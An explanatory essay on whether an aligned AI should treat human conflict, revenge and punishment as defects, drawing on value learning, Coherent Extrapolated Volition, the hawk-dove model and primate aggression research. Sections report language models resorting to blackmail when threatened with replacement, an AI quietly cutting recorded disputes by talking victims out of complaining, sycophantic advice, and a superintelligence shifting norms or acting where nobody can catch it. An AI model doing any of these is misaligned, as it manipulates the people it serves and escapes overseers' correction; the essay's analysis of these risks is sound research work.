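# Should an aligned AI treat human conflict behaviours as defects to be removed?

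## What does it mean to treat human conflict as a defect?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with what people value. Human conflict complicates that aim. People compete, threaten one another, punish and take revenge, and they often regret it afterwards. A system built to serve people could treat such behaviour as a defect and try to reduce it. It could also find that people value or depend on some of it.

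Some mediators already use AI systems. *AI入驻调解室！泰晤士小镇完成首例智能辅助调解* (韩, 2026), a local news report from Shanghai, describes a dispute over a rent deposit in a neighbourhood called Thames Town. A landlord had kept 2,000 yuan from a departing tenant, citing poor cleaning and broken floor tiles. The tenant admitted the problems but thought the sum was too high. An AI assistant transcribed the conversation, sorted each side's claims and evidence, and prompted the mediator, Yao Lili, to check the paperwork. The landlord had an invoice for a little over 300 yuan of cleaning, but no quote, repair bill or photograph for the tiles. They agreed that the landlord would return 1,100 yuan and keep 900. Yao said that AI helps a mediator see the problem faster, but that it still takes a person to know when to cite the law and when to calm people down.

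A far more capable system might manage all the disputes of a town like this one. It would read every lease, predict deposit quarrels weeks ahead, and reword the messages between landlord and tenant so that neither got angry. Within a year, nobody would come to the mediation room. The system could have achieved this by making leases fairer or by making tenants less inclined to object, and the number of disputes would be zero either way. Yet the tenant's objection got him 1,100 yuan back, and the expectation that tenants will object may stop other landlords from keeping whole deposits. Should a system that serves the town try to eliminate these quarrels?

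### The terms

*Conflict behaviour* is any act by which people oppose one another, from argument and rivalry to threats, punishment, revenge and violence. The term covers both a tenant's complaint and a stabbing, so hardly anyone would want to keep or remove all of it.

To *treat* a conflict behaviour *as a defect* is to count it as an error to be corrected, not as something people value or need. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) makes a related point with an example from chess. A machine that assumes people always act rationally might watch a player lose and conclude that the player wanted to lose, when the better reading is that the player made a mistake. Some quarrels are also mistakes. A man who shouts at his neighbour and apologises the next morning has gone wrong by his own standards. A man who does not apologise and would do it again is a harder case,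 because an observer needs some standard other than the man's own to call his shouting a defect.

People can also want to limit conflict without considering it a defect. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes society as a group of people who may disagree fundamentally but are held together by norms and institutions for resolving conflict. On this view, disagreement is normal and the fault lies in escalation, so AI safety should aim to moderate inevitable conflicts before they get out of control. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) adds that when people disagree about values and facts cannot settle the matter, the disagreement should stay visible in their deliberations. This is a good reason to protect argument, but extending it to revenge or violence would need much more justification.

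An *aligned AI* is an AI whose aims and conduct match what the people it serves value, on some stated account of what that is. An exchange on LessWrong, an online forum with a long interest in AI risk, shows why the account needs to be stated. In June 2022 a user asked *What will happen when an all-reaching AGI starts attempting to fix human character flaws?* (2022). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) The user worried that such a system would remove human failings even where this hurt people. One commenter replied that a truly aligned superintelligence would not "help" in that way, and could explain quite simply why such help makes no sense. The commenter granted that nobody can give that explanation yet, and thought this was a big part of why alignment remains unsolved. The reply may well be right, but it makes the answer part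 of the meaning of "aligned", so a developer still has to say which account of human values rules out the unwanted help.

A *social function* is a benefit that a behaviour brings to a group today, as distinct from the advantage that made it evolve. People claim a social function for punishment more often than for any other behaviour. In *second-party punishment*, the victim punishes the wrongdoer, as when the landlord keeps money to punish the tenant for his carelessness. In *third-party punishment*, someone other than the victim does so, as when a neighbour who thinks the landlord greedy stops greeting him.

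Much of the experimental evidence on punishment comes from the *public goods game*. Suppose four players each get 20 coins and decide how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and splits equally among them. A player gets back only half a coin for each coin they put in, so each does best by keeping everything. Yet each player finishes with 40 coins if everyone gives everything and with 20 if nobody gives.

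### The AI's own drives, and ours

Discussions of AI and human aggression often conflate three questions: whether an AI should itself have aggressive or competitive drives, whether it should count such drives among the things people value, and whether it should act to reduce them in people.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) asks which human social drives designers should copy into a hypothetical AI that learns roughly as the human brain does. Two of the drives he describes make people enjoy their friends' pleasure and their friends' good opinion of them. Each has a hostile counterpart directed at enemies. "Schadenfreude Reward" makes a person want to see enemies suffer, and "Provocation Reward" makes a person want to pick fights with them. Byrnes would leave both hostile drives out. He thinks the AI could still fight bullies, using sympathy for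 the victims and ordinary planning. He is less sure whether an AI without any spite would be worse at simulating what other people feel. If so, it might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, reach a similar conclusion, starting from a concern about wars between AI systems. They define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions, and they count vengefulness as one form of it. A spiteful agent minds a ruinous conflict less because the other side's losses please it. They still want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, and they admit that telling well-judged punishment from spite is an open problem. So designers could, in principle, build an AI that punishes without being motivated by spite.

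None of this settles anything about people. A referee does not need to want to win, but would misunderstand the job by concluding that the players should not want to win either.

The questions do overlap on training data. An AI that learns by imitating people who retaliate even when it gains them nothing may become spiteful itself, and Macé and colleagues suggest filtering such examples out of the human feedback. This looks like a sensible way to shape the AI's character. But the same examples are also evidence of what people care about, and a system that has never seen them may be worse at working out why a cheated tenant wants more than his money back.

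It is harder to say whether an AI should count aggressive and competitive drives among human values. Russell proposes that machines pursue people's preferences while remaining uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do, say, ask for and permit. He lists "the preferences of evil individuals" as an open problem, along with relative preferences, such as the wish to have more than one's neighbour. The wish to win is also relative, since one person can satisfy it only if another loses. An AI that accepted this wish as real would still have to decide how much weight to give it against the wishes of the people who would lose.

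How the system then treats people is a separate question. It might decide that the tenant's wish for revenge isn't part of what he values on reflection, and still leave him alone. Or it might accept the wish as genuine and restrain him anyway, because the landlord's safety matters more. Russell worries that a machine might gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Tenants who didn't mind losing their deposits, for example, would be easier to serve. He also imagines machines that choose to stand back so that people have to exert themselves and keep their vigour, but he doubts that people will be far-sighted enough to build them that way.

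The example of the imagined town depends on what the system believes people value and what it does to them, and hardly at all on the system's own temperament.

### From refusing to help to changing people

The mildest thing an AI can do about a quarrel is decline to take part. If a tenant asks a chatbot to draft a threatening letter and it refuses, he can still write the letter himself or decide against it.

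Advice from AI reaches further, and at present it often encourages conflict. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often, even when users described deception or other harm. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single exchange with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. In the study's 2025 preprint, willingness to repair was 28% lower than with a non-flattering model when the chat was hypothetical, and 10% lower when it was live. The flattering replies mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of the reason. Participants also trusted the flattering model more. The experiments measured intentions straight after a chat, so we don't know how many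 friendships suffered, but they show that an AI can change how people intend to handle a quarrel even when nobody has asked it to.

An AI mediator works with both sides of a dispute. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, gave participants in a dispute an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI reduced negative emotion more than the human novices did and suggested more trade-offs. It may also have helped the parties find deals that left both better off, but that result was only marginally significant. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) made a harder comparison, with professional mediators, but only on preparing people for mediation. In its two studies, built around a conflict between roommates, participants rated their preparation about as highly with the AI as with the professionals. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues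 (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, applied AI mediation to online quarrels, where nobody has asked for a mediator. Their system first assesses how fair and how heated a conversation is, then writes messages meant to calm it.

A system can also filter what people see. It might hold back the landlord's rude message, or push the tenant's complaint so far down the neighbourhood feed that nobody reads it. Filtering can stop two people from finding out that they disagree, which they need to know for mediation to work.

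Enforcing rules is more forceful but easier to see. The town's system might itself rule on the deposit and move the money. How much of this the law should allow is still unsettled. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too heavily on AI, and the question of how to tell how much reliance is too much.

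In the most extreme case, an AI changes people's dispositions so that they no longer feel the urge to fight. It might do this on purpose or as a by-product of being pleasant. Lena Slachmuijlder, a peacebuilding adviser writing for the Kroc Institute (2026), argues that the by-product is already a danger. AI companions have no needs of their own and rarely push back, so people who get used to them may lose the ability to negotiate and to live with disagreement. "Conflict is not failure", she writes. The studies she mentions found that talking politics with AI hardened people's views and that AI companions endorsed harmful ideas. It is plausible that people also get worse at handling conflict, but those findings don't establish it. Slachmuijlder recommends AI tools that let people practise negotiation or talk through controversial subjects. These would also change people's dispositions, but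 with the aim of helping them handle conflict better.

These interventions are hard to rank from gentle to severe. A ruling may cost the tenant his whole deposit, but he knows about it and can appeal. A filter takes nothing from him that he can see. If the system has softened his temper, he will not want to appeal, so others can no longer judge from his silence whether he got a fair deal.

### What is revenge for?

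People who defend some form of conflict usually argue that it has a purpose, which can mean at least three things. The behaviour may have evolved because it helped those who engaged in it. It may benefit the group now. Or people may value it, whatever its origin or effects.

Suppose the Thames Town tenant moves to another city, still sore about his 900 yuan, and takes revenge by spending a weekend writing a long public account of his landlord's conduct (this part is invented). Macé and colleagues think deterrence is a likely explanation for why people evolved to take revenge, since others think twice before wronging someone who is known to hit back. But this tenant will never rent from this landlord again, and nobody in his new city has heard of the affair, so his weekend's work gives him no protection.

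The town may still benefit, because future tenants can read the tenant's account and photograph their floor tiles before moving in. But if he exaggerated, a fairly decent landlord loses business and the town is worse off, even though the tenant's anger was the same in both cases.

The tenant may value only seeing the landlord squirm, without a thought for future tenants, which would be typical. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, which gathered evidence that people choosing how to take revenge are not consciously thinking about deterrence, and sometimes choose forms of revenge that make little sense as deterrence. They conclude that, if those findings hold up, vengefulness has either spread beyond its original purpose of deterrence or had other causes to begin with. The tenant may also feel foolish by Monday and delete the whole thing, in which case he may not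 have valued it even on Saturday.

Each sense therefore needs its own evidence. Learning why revenge evolved would not tell an AI whether the town needs it. To find that out, the AI would have to compare how people treat one another with and without revenge. Even if they treated one another better without it, the AI would still not know whether the tenant would agree to lose the urge. And if revenge clearly benefited the town, there would still be a moral question, rather than one about function, of whether usefulness is reason enough to keep a behaviour that hurts people.

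## Why might an AI built to serve people try to remove conflict?

*Value learning* means inferring what people want from what they do, say or approve. This is hard because the system has to distinguish preferences from mistakes, as Russell's example of a losing chess player shows. It may then try to correct whatever it counts as a mistake.

### Preference or mistake?

Behaviour alone cannot settle this sorting, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a "planner". The reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's good sense and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

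A man who finds that his neighbour has scraped his car might go out that night and scratch the neighbour's door. He may want revenge (+1 for retaliating, −1 for letting it go) and be good at getting what he wants. Or he may want peace (−1 for retaliating, +1 for letting it go), but his planner, the process that turns rewards into actions, picks the wrong option when he is angry. He may also want nothing at all and have a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the rewards are. All three accounts predict the scratch. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the rewards.

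Watching the man for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes an observer who knows what he would do in every possible situation. If he apologises the next morning, that also needs explaining. He may be sorry, or he may have enjoyed his revenge and want to avoid a second scrape.

The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest account doesn't work either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an account. If p is the planner and R is the reward function, the reversed planner −p treats every reward as its opposite. Reversing both leaves the behaviour unchanged, since −p(−R) = p(R), and the program for the reversed pair needs little more than two extra minus signs. "He wants revenge and pursues it well" is therefore about as simple as "he wants peace and always acts against it".

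Most people would find it believable that he wants peace but loses control when provoked. That account is probably longer than either of the other two, because it has to specify when anger takes over and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it, and their results depend on choosing a "reasonable" programming language. Still, they point out that people have looked for thousands of years for a simple rule that separates wants from errors, without finding one.

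People often agree about which of one another's actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people probably want and what counts as sensible conduct, which cannot be learned from observation. A designer has to give an AI some assumptions of this kind, and these can determine whether it treats revenge as a mistake even before it has seen anyone take revenge.

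Designers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value to them. Suppose a man retaliates on eight provocations out of ten. The odds are four to one, so the AI infers that he values retaliation more than restraint by ln 4, or about 1.4 units. The more often he retaliates, the more the AI will infer that he values it. Now suppose the designer assumes instead that an act is a mistake if the person regrets it, and the man regrets all eight retaliations. The AI will then count all eight as defects. Nothing in this argument implies that an AI would favour removing conflict in particular, but an assumption as harmless-sounding as "people know best what they want when they are calm" would be enough to make it do so.

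The essay *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes evolutionary psychology as a source for the missing assumption. The field explains why people value what they do, and it could also provide a "theory of errors" for cases where they act outside the conditions that shaped their instincts. On this account, a tenant who takes revenge on a landlord he will never meet again may be making an error, while a shopkeeper who turns away a thief from the same street is not. This would at least give the AI a principled way to tell such cases apart. But under a strict version, reproductive success would be the test of a mistake, so contraception would count as one.

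### The people we wish we were

Designers could also ask the AI to serve what people would want after reflection. The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which an AI would work out what humanity would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. It would act where those wishes agree.

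Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should not simply hand him box A. In a second case, Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. A machine that could inspect Fred's mind would detect that he just hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to hate nobody. If he hated less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is no part of what Fred wants in the sense that matters. He distinguishes "human", meaning what we are, from "humane", meaning what we wish we were.

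The same reasoning could apply to much other conflict behaviour. Many people are ashamed of their grudges and would rather not have them. If most of humanity disowned grudges on reflection, an AI that followed this proposal might try to reduce them. But removing Fred's hatred would go well beyond refusing to kill Steve for him, because it would change Fred himself. A man who hopes to outgrow his hatred may not want a machine to delete it.

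Yudkowsky saw this danger. He mentions *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from all pain and distress with no regard for their liberty. His list of things worth keeping includes naughtiness and "juvenile mischief". He wanted the system to require less agreement to prevent something than to steer everyone towards one particular future. Stopping a murder, for example, would require far less agreement than making everybody placid. A strong, settled preference among 10% of humanity might also outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%, which could protect people who care a great deal about being allowed to quarrel. He also thought the system should set a few background rules that people can understand and leave the details of their lives alone.

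Most of these protections are less secure than they look. In the same essay, Yudkowsky reclassifies the rules about agreement as features of a pleasant place to live, which humanity's extrapolated wishes might or might not include. He had already put the background rules in that category. Whether people keep their quarrels would then depend on the extrapolation. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* expresses doubt that the process would converge on a single answer, and reports that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

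Byrnes thinks people's wishes to be better come mostly from wanting approval. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he argues that the desires people endorse are roughly those that would impress their friends and idols. If he is right, Fred disowns his hatred partly because the people he admires would disown it too. A man whose friends admire vengeance might instead disown his reluctance to take it. Yudkowsky's method might still correct for this by giving both men more knowledge and better company, but somebody would have to decide which company is better.

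### Fewer disputes, more wrongs

An AI could also remove conflict without holding any view about what people want, because someone has told it to reduce a number, such as the number of recorded disputes. That number is a tempting *proxy*, or measurable stand-in, for social peace.

Suppose the people of a town suffer 100 wrongs in a year, such as withheld deposits and unpaid invoices, and the victims dispute 60 of them. (The figures are invented.) The town's AI considers two plans. Plan A makes contracts clearer and checks on landlords, which reduces the wrongs to 50. Victims still dispute three in five, so there are 30 disputes. Plan B talks victims into letting things go, so that they dispute only one wrong in ten. Landlords and customers notice that few victims object any more, and the wrongs rise to 150, but there are only 15 disputes.

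| | Wrongs | Disputes | Wrongs that nobody disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Plan A | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Plan B | 150 | 15 | 135 |

The number of disputes is the number of wrongs multiplied by the share that victims dispute. A system that minimises disputes gets the same credit for reducing either one, and calming a tenant may be easier than reforming a landlord. The system will choose a plan with half as many disputes as the alternative, even if that plan has three times as many wrongs.

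The rise to 150 assumes that complaints deter people from doing wrong, which needs its own evidence. But the system would choose plan B even without that assumption. If wrongs stayed at 100, plan B would produce only 10 disputes, an even better score, and the town would still suffer twice as many wrongs as under plan A.

Towns learn about most wrongs from complaints, so counting wrongs instead of disputes would not reliably fix the problem. Under plan B, an auditor who read the files would see disputes fall from 60 to 15 and might recommend the system to other towns. A survey of victims would do little better if the AI had persuaded them not to mind. Random checks of leases and invoices would be more reliable, because they don't depend on anyone objecting.

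Who is at fault depends on what the operator wanted. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, in which it takes account of everyone it affects. In one of the paper's examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, finds out that it is greatly increasing political polarisation, and leaves it running. The system does exactly what Mark wants but harms other people. A property company that wanted quiet tenants and got them is in the same position as Mark. A council that wanted fairness but asked for fewer disputes has misstated its own goal, and could correct it. Better engineering won't help the company's tenants, and for cases like theirs Korinek and Balwit look to laws, norms and other outside rules.

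Persuading people to let things go is not sinister in itself. Korinek and Balwit observe that much of human culture, including religion and morals, reprograms people's goals so that societies run more harmoniously. A priest who preaches forgiveness does this too. But he normally also tells thieves to stop stealing, and his pay doesn't depend on how few parishioners complain.

### The case for a filter

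Removing conflict could also be a deliberate design choice rather than a malfunction. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues for filtering some human values out of AI because evolution and culture shaped our values for short-term survival and tribal cohesion, and large technological societies need something else. It also cites UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent "discipline" in a given month, and that about 30% of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, believe a proper upbringing requires physical punishment. In those countries, an AI that faithfully served local preferences would help parents hit their children.

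An AI aligned with local preferences would also strengthen the conditions that produced them. Where officials are corrupt, favouring relatives and expecting strangers to cheat is sensible. Once everyone does so, honest institutions become harder to build. Kazeev and Phan fear that such an AI would supply fluent advice and justifications for these habits, making them harder to escape.

One proposal sets minimum standards that no local preference can override. The AI's objective is competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, and it must do so accurately, honestly and lawfully. Where these standards allow, it should follow local conventions on matters such as language and formality, and present the range of views where reasonable people differ, as they do over individualism and collectivism. It should not adapt to a local view that bribery is acceptable.

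This floor separates quarrels by the means people use. A cheated tenant could get help with an accurate public complaint, a boycott or a lawsuit, but not with a forged invoice or intimidation. His wish to see the landlord squirm violates none of the four standards.

The evolutionary argument is weaker than the argument from present-day harm because a trait's origin does not settle whether it is useful now, as with revenge. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* traces our sense of fairness to the same ancestral conditions. To justify filtering a behaviour, Kazeev and Phan need to show that it does harm today. For beating children, they can cite the World Health Organization on damage to development and mental health. They would need separate evidence that rivalry or anger at being cheated does harm.

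The proposal is about what developers should train AI systems to do, and it does not authorise editing people. The floor also rules out using deception to carry out plan B. Kazeev and Phan point out that a system trained purely on good outcomes would learn to tell beneficial lies, since patients who are overconfident about a treatment are more likely to stick to it. They therefore forbid benevolent deception, however good its results. They see this as an advantage over Yudkowsky's proposal, under which an AI would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approved. Under their floor, an AI could not falsely tell a tenant that his claim was hopeless.

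But the AI could truthfully tell the tenant that lawsuits are stressful and that most people feel better once they move on. If it told every tenant this, it would have carried out plan B honestly and lawfully. Only the standard of competence could still rule this out. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines how to measure competence, so an assistant that merely calms down a tenant who wants his money back has failed if it works for him, but succeeded if it works for a town that has ordered calm. They also recommend that developers grade systems on correlated proxies when they cannot observe an outcome. The number of disputes may correlate well with the number of wrongs, but only until an AI starts trying to reduce disputes.

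### An AI without spite

As described earlier, Byrnes would filter only the AI's own motives, leaving out the drives to enjoy the suffering of enemies and to pick fights with them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he suggests that a powerful AI with only one of the remaining drives, "Sympathy Reward" (the drive to enjoy other people's pleasure), would pursue bliss ruthlessly, for instance by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Quarrels are unpleasant, so such an AI would presumably end them too, including those that people need to have, even though it had no spiteful drives of its own.

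Byrnes hopes that a second drive, the wish for other people's good opinion, would restrain this one. He believes this "Approval Reward" leads people to take pride in their honesty, respect others' preferences and follow norms. In his 2025 post he adds that it also leads people to shun and punish those who break norms, so designers who copied it would have to watch for that too. He has two worries about relying on it, and presents each as an argument between an imagined pessimist and an imagined optimist.

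One worry is that norm-following depends on a balance of power. The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could plan so that nobody would ever catch it, and then nothing would hold it back. People also behave badly when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist replies that Byrnes dreads being caught even by people who wouldn't much mind the lie, and happily annoys people when he is sure he is right, so he must care more about being an honest person than about getting away with things. The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes concludes that some motives do survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup.

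The other worry is that an AI that wanted bliss and also wanted to respect social norms might gradually shift the norms until they permitted what it wanted. For example, it could make complaining seem a little ruder every year without ever breaking a rule. The optimist answers that an AI with foresight would notice what it was doing and disapprove. Byrnes thinks the problem is solvable in principle, though a developer could still get the balance between the two drives wrong.

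Byrnes is reasoning from introspection and a few examples about a kind of AI that does not exist yet, so he can identify risks but not estimate how likely they are. The worry about power also applies to human quarrels, though Byrnes does not make this connection. If people behave well partly because others can catch and shame them, an AI that made everyone too mild to shame anybody would remove one of the things that keep people honest. It would also leave fewer people willing to object to the AI.

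### Is coercion part of ordinary exchange?

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, doubt that anyone can filter conflict out cleanly. They start from experiments in which Anthropic researchers put language models into simulated situations with conflicting goals or a threat of replacement, and many leading models resorted to blackmail. They think the models had learned how people deal with one another, though many people took the blackmail as a sign that something had gone wrong inside the models.

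Sornette and colleagues rely on the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who sorts human relationships into four kinds: sharing within a group, deferring to authority, keeping things even, and trading at a price. Blackmail combines authority and trade, because the blackmailer both imposes terms and names a price. Sornette and colleagues say it differs only in degree from ultimatums, debt traps and take-it-or-leave-it contracts. A model that has learned to bargain has therefore learned most of what it needs for blackmail. They call the hope of fully eliminating such behaviour through constraints "largely illusory", and warn that a model trained on sanitised examples would be brittle, like an immune system that developed in sterile isolation.

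Offers and threats lie on a continuum, but they differ in what happens to the person who refuses. A man who turns down an overpriced flat is no worse off than before he saw it, while a man who refuses a blackmailer is worse off than if they had never met. Some intermediate cases are hard because refusing does harm even without a threat, as when the overpriced flat is the only one in town. An AI mediator could ask what would happen to each side if that side refused, and treat offers differently from threats.

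The fact that models learn coercion from human records is evidence that coercion is common in those records, but not that people need it. Sornette and colleagues give examples of harsh practices that once helped groups survive, such as abandoning old people in times of extreme scarcity. Those examples could equally support Kazeev and Phan, since there is little reason to keep a practice suited to famine when there is enough food. Sornette and colleagues themselves base a minimal morality on limiting suffering, which is reason enough to object to much human conflict. They also accept that constraints on models are essential for reducing risk in many settings, even if those constraints can fail under pressure.

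Their warning about brittleness rests on analogy, but it is plausible in one respect. A mediator who has never come across blackmail may not recognise a polite letter as a threat. This is a reason for an AI to understand coercion, which it can do without coercing anyone, as detectives do. Sornette and colleagues likewise say that a model can represent a strategy without always acting on it. They want developers to disclose which kinds of human behaviour they have filtered out of a model, so users know where it may have blind spots.

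They also recommend keeping friction "where friction is functional", as in waiting periods and multi-step approvals, which slow down decisions that would be hard to reverse. A tenant who refuses an unfair deduction similarly slows his landlord down. But they don't assume every balance of threats is worth preserving. They describe nuclear deterrence as fragile, and say it lasts because states would punish any deviation at once, not because it is best for everyone. We would have to study people rather than language models to find out which human quarrels are functional in this sense.

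## Why did humans evolve to fight and compete?

A tendency such as aggression spreads when individuals who have it leave more surviving offspring than those who lack it, so a widespread behaviour has usually benefited some individuals, though not necessarily the group.

### Hawks and doves

In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price began to analyse contests between animals as games. The hawk-dove model, which grew out of their work, shows how natural selection can maintain a harmful behaviour. Two animals want the same prize, worth V = 2 (the units can be thought of as offspring). A hawk fights until one side is injured, which reduces the loser's payoff by C = 8. A dove makes a show of wanting the prize but retreats if the other attacks. Two doves get half the prize each, on average. Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 8, which averages −3.

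| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk gets | −3 | 2 |
| A dove gets | 0 | 1 |

If a share p of the population are hawks and animals meet at random, a hawk averages 2 − 5p and a dove 1 − p. These averages are equal when p = V/C = 1/4. Hawks do better than doves and multiply below that share, but above it they meet each other too often and decline. The population settles at 25% hawks, where both types average 0.75. A population of only doves would average 1, but it could not last, because a lone hawk among doves gets 2.

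So aggression can benefit individuals and still leave the population worse off. Hawks persist even though the population doesn't need them.

Hawks are hard to get rid of, though. If somebody turns most of them into doves, leaving hawks as only 5% of the population, the doves' average payoff rises to 0.95. But the remaining hawks average 1.75, so their share will climb back to 25% unless the intervention never stops.

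Things get worse if some of the animals were only fighting back. A third type, the retaliator, behaves like a dove until another animal attacks it, then fights like a hawk. In a population of retaliators, nobody fights and each gets 1. A lone hawk has to fight everyone it meets and averages −3, so it dies out. Replacing some of the retaliators with doves has no visible effect, because there is still no fighting. But if d is the share of doves, a lone hawk averages 5d − 3, which exceeds everyone else's 1 once d passes 80%. Past that point, hawks can invade.

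The model leaves out reputation, alliances and police, and these payoffs are only illustrations. We would need evidence about people and their ancestors to tell whether human aggression resembles the hawk's or the retaliator's.

### Two kinds of aggression

*Reactive aggression* is impulsive violence in response to provocation or threat, as when a man finds his car scraped and punches his neighbour. *Proactive aggression* is planned violence in pursuit of a goal, as when he waits a week and goes round with two friends. *Two types of aggression in human evolution* (Wrangham, 2018) argues that the two differ in their neural pathways, development and function, and that humans combine them in an unusual way. Like bonobos, we have a lower propensity for reactive aggression than chimpanzees, but we share chimpanzees' high propensity for proactive aggression, which bonobos lack. Wrangham thinks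 this explains the long philosophical dispute over whether people are naturally violent, because followers of Hobbes were right about planned violence and followers of Rousseau were right about impulsive violence.

Wrangham cites an estimate that fights within human groups are a hundred to a thousand times rarer than among wild chimpanzees or bonobos. Yet in an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2019), he said that very few species, wolves among them, kill adults of their own species at higher rates than humans do.

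Harvard Gazette's *Deadly violence a natural tendency in chimps, study finds* (2014) reports on an analysis of 18 chimpanzee sites and four bonobo sites, which found no association between violence and any measure of human impact. This counts against the suspicion of some researchers that chimpanzees kill one another only because humans have disturbed them. Killings are common among chimpanzees in eastern Africa but much rarer in the west, where observers of some populations have never recorded one.

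Bonobos are more aggressive than their reputation suggests, although nobody has confirmed a killing by one. In *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024) used records from observers who followed one male at a time, covering 12 bonobos for a total of 2,047 hours and 14 chimpanzees for 7,309 hours. The bonobos were involved in aggressive acts 2.8 times as often as the chimpanzees, and the gap was slightly wider for acts involving physical contact. Male bonobos mostly attacked other males and rarely females, whereas male chimpanzees attacked both.

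Mouginot and colleagues suggest, drawing on the hawk-dove model, that male chimpanzees may fight less often than male bonobos because their fights are more dangerous. A male chimpanzee who starts a fight may face his opponent's allies too, and several males together can kill him. Coalitions took part in 13% of the male chimpanzees' attacks but only 1% of the male bonobos'. In the model, raising the penalty for injury from 8 to 20 reduces the stable share of hawks from 25% to 10% and raises the average payoff from 0.75 to 0.9. The data come from only five communities, but a count of fights alone would make the male chimpanzees there look more peaceful than the male bonobos.

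### Equality among foragers

Humans became much less quick to fight, which is puzzling if a strong and aggressive male can take what he wants. Christopher Boehm, an anthropologist who studied equality among hunter-gatherers, proposed that weaker men banded together against such males.

In most primate groups with several males, an alpha male dominates the others because he can beat each of them in a fight. Mobile hunter-gatherers typically have no such man. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, describes Boehm's explanation, the "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which a coalition of the majority stops any individual from taking control. If a man tries, the others first ridicule him, then reprimand him, then shun him, and kill him only as a last resort. The group usually chooses an executioner in advance, typically one of the man's relatives, who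 ambushes him. Choosing a relative presumably makes it less likely that another family will want revenge.

According to Boehm, some people in such a camp do want to dominate, and equality lasts because the rest are prepared to act together against them. A visitor might therefore see little boasting or bullying even though the wish to dominate is present. Such a camp is much closer to a population of retaliators than to one of doves.

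A coalition that can safely kill the strongest man in the group can kill anyone else too, including people who have bullied nobody. As Wrangham (2021) explains in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, a reputation as a troublemaker, a competitor or a bringer of bad luck could get someone killed. People therefore had good reason to conform as well as to be kind.

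### Did executions make us calmer?

Boehm and Wrangham think such killings changed human nature. If groups kept executing men who were quick to attack, those men would have left fewer children, and people would have become calmer over thousands of generations. Wrangham calls this *self-domestication* because it resembles the way breeders select the tamest animals.

Execution is itself violent, but it is planned, and the men executed were often those who lashed out. Selection could therefore reduce reactive aggression and leave the capacity for planned killing intact.

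Much of the evidence comes from bones. Domesticated mammals tend to have shorter faces, smaller teeth, lighter bodies and smaller differences between the sexes than their wild ancestors. Soviet researchers bred silver foxes and mink purely for docility, and other features of domestication appeared too. The earliest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*, about 315,000 years old, already have shorter faces and smaller teeth than earlier humans, and the trend continued. Genetic comparisons with Neanderthals also point to changes affecting the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that many researchers suspect links tameness to anatomy.

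Wrangham considered nine explanations for the decline in reactive aggression among humans. He objects that most of them don't explain how aggressive males were physically stopped. Women may have preferred gentle men, and hunters may have chosen cooperative partners, but an aggressive male could still have forced himself on the women and stolen the hunters' meat, much as a male lion eats what the females kill.

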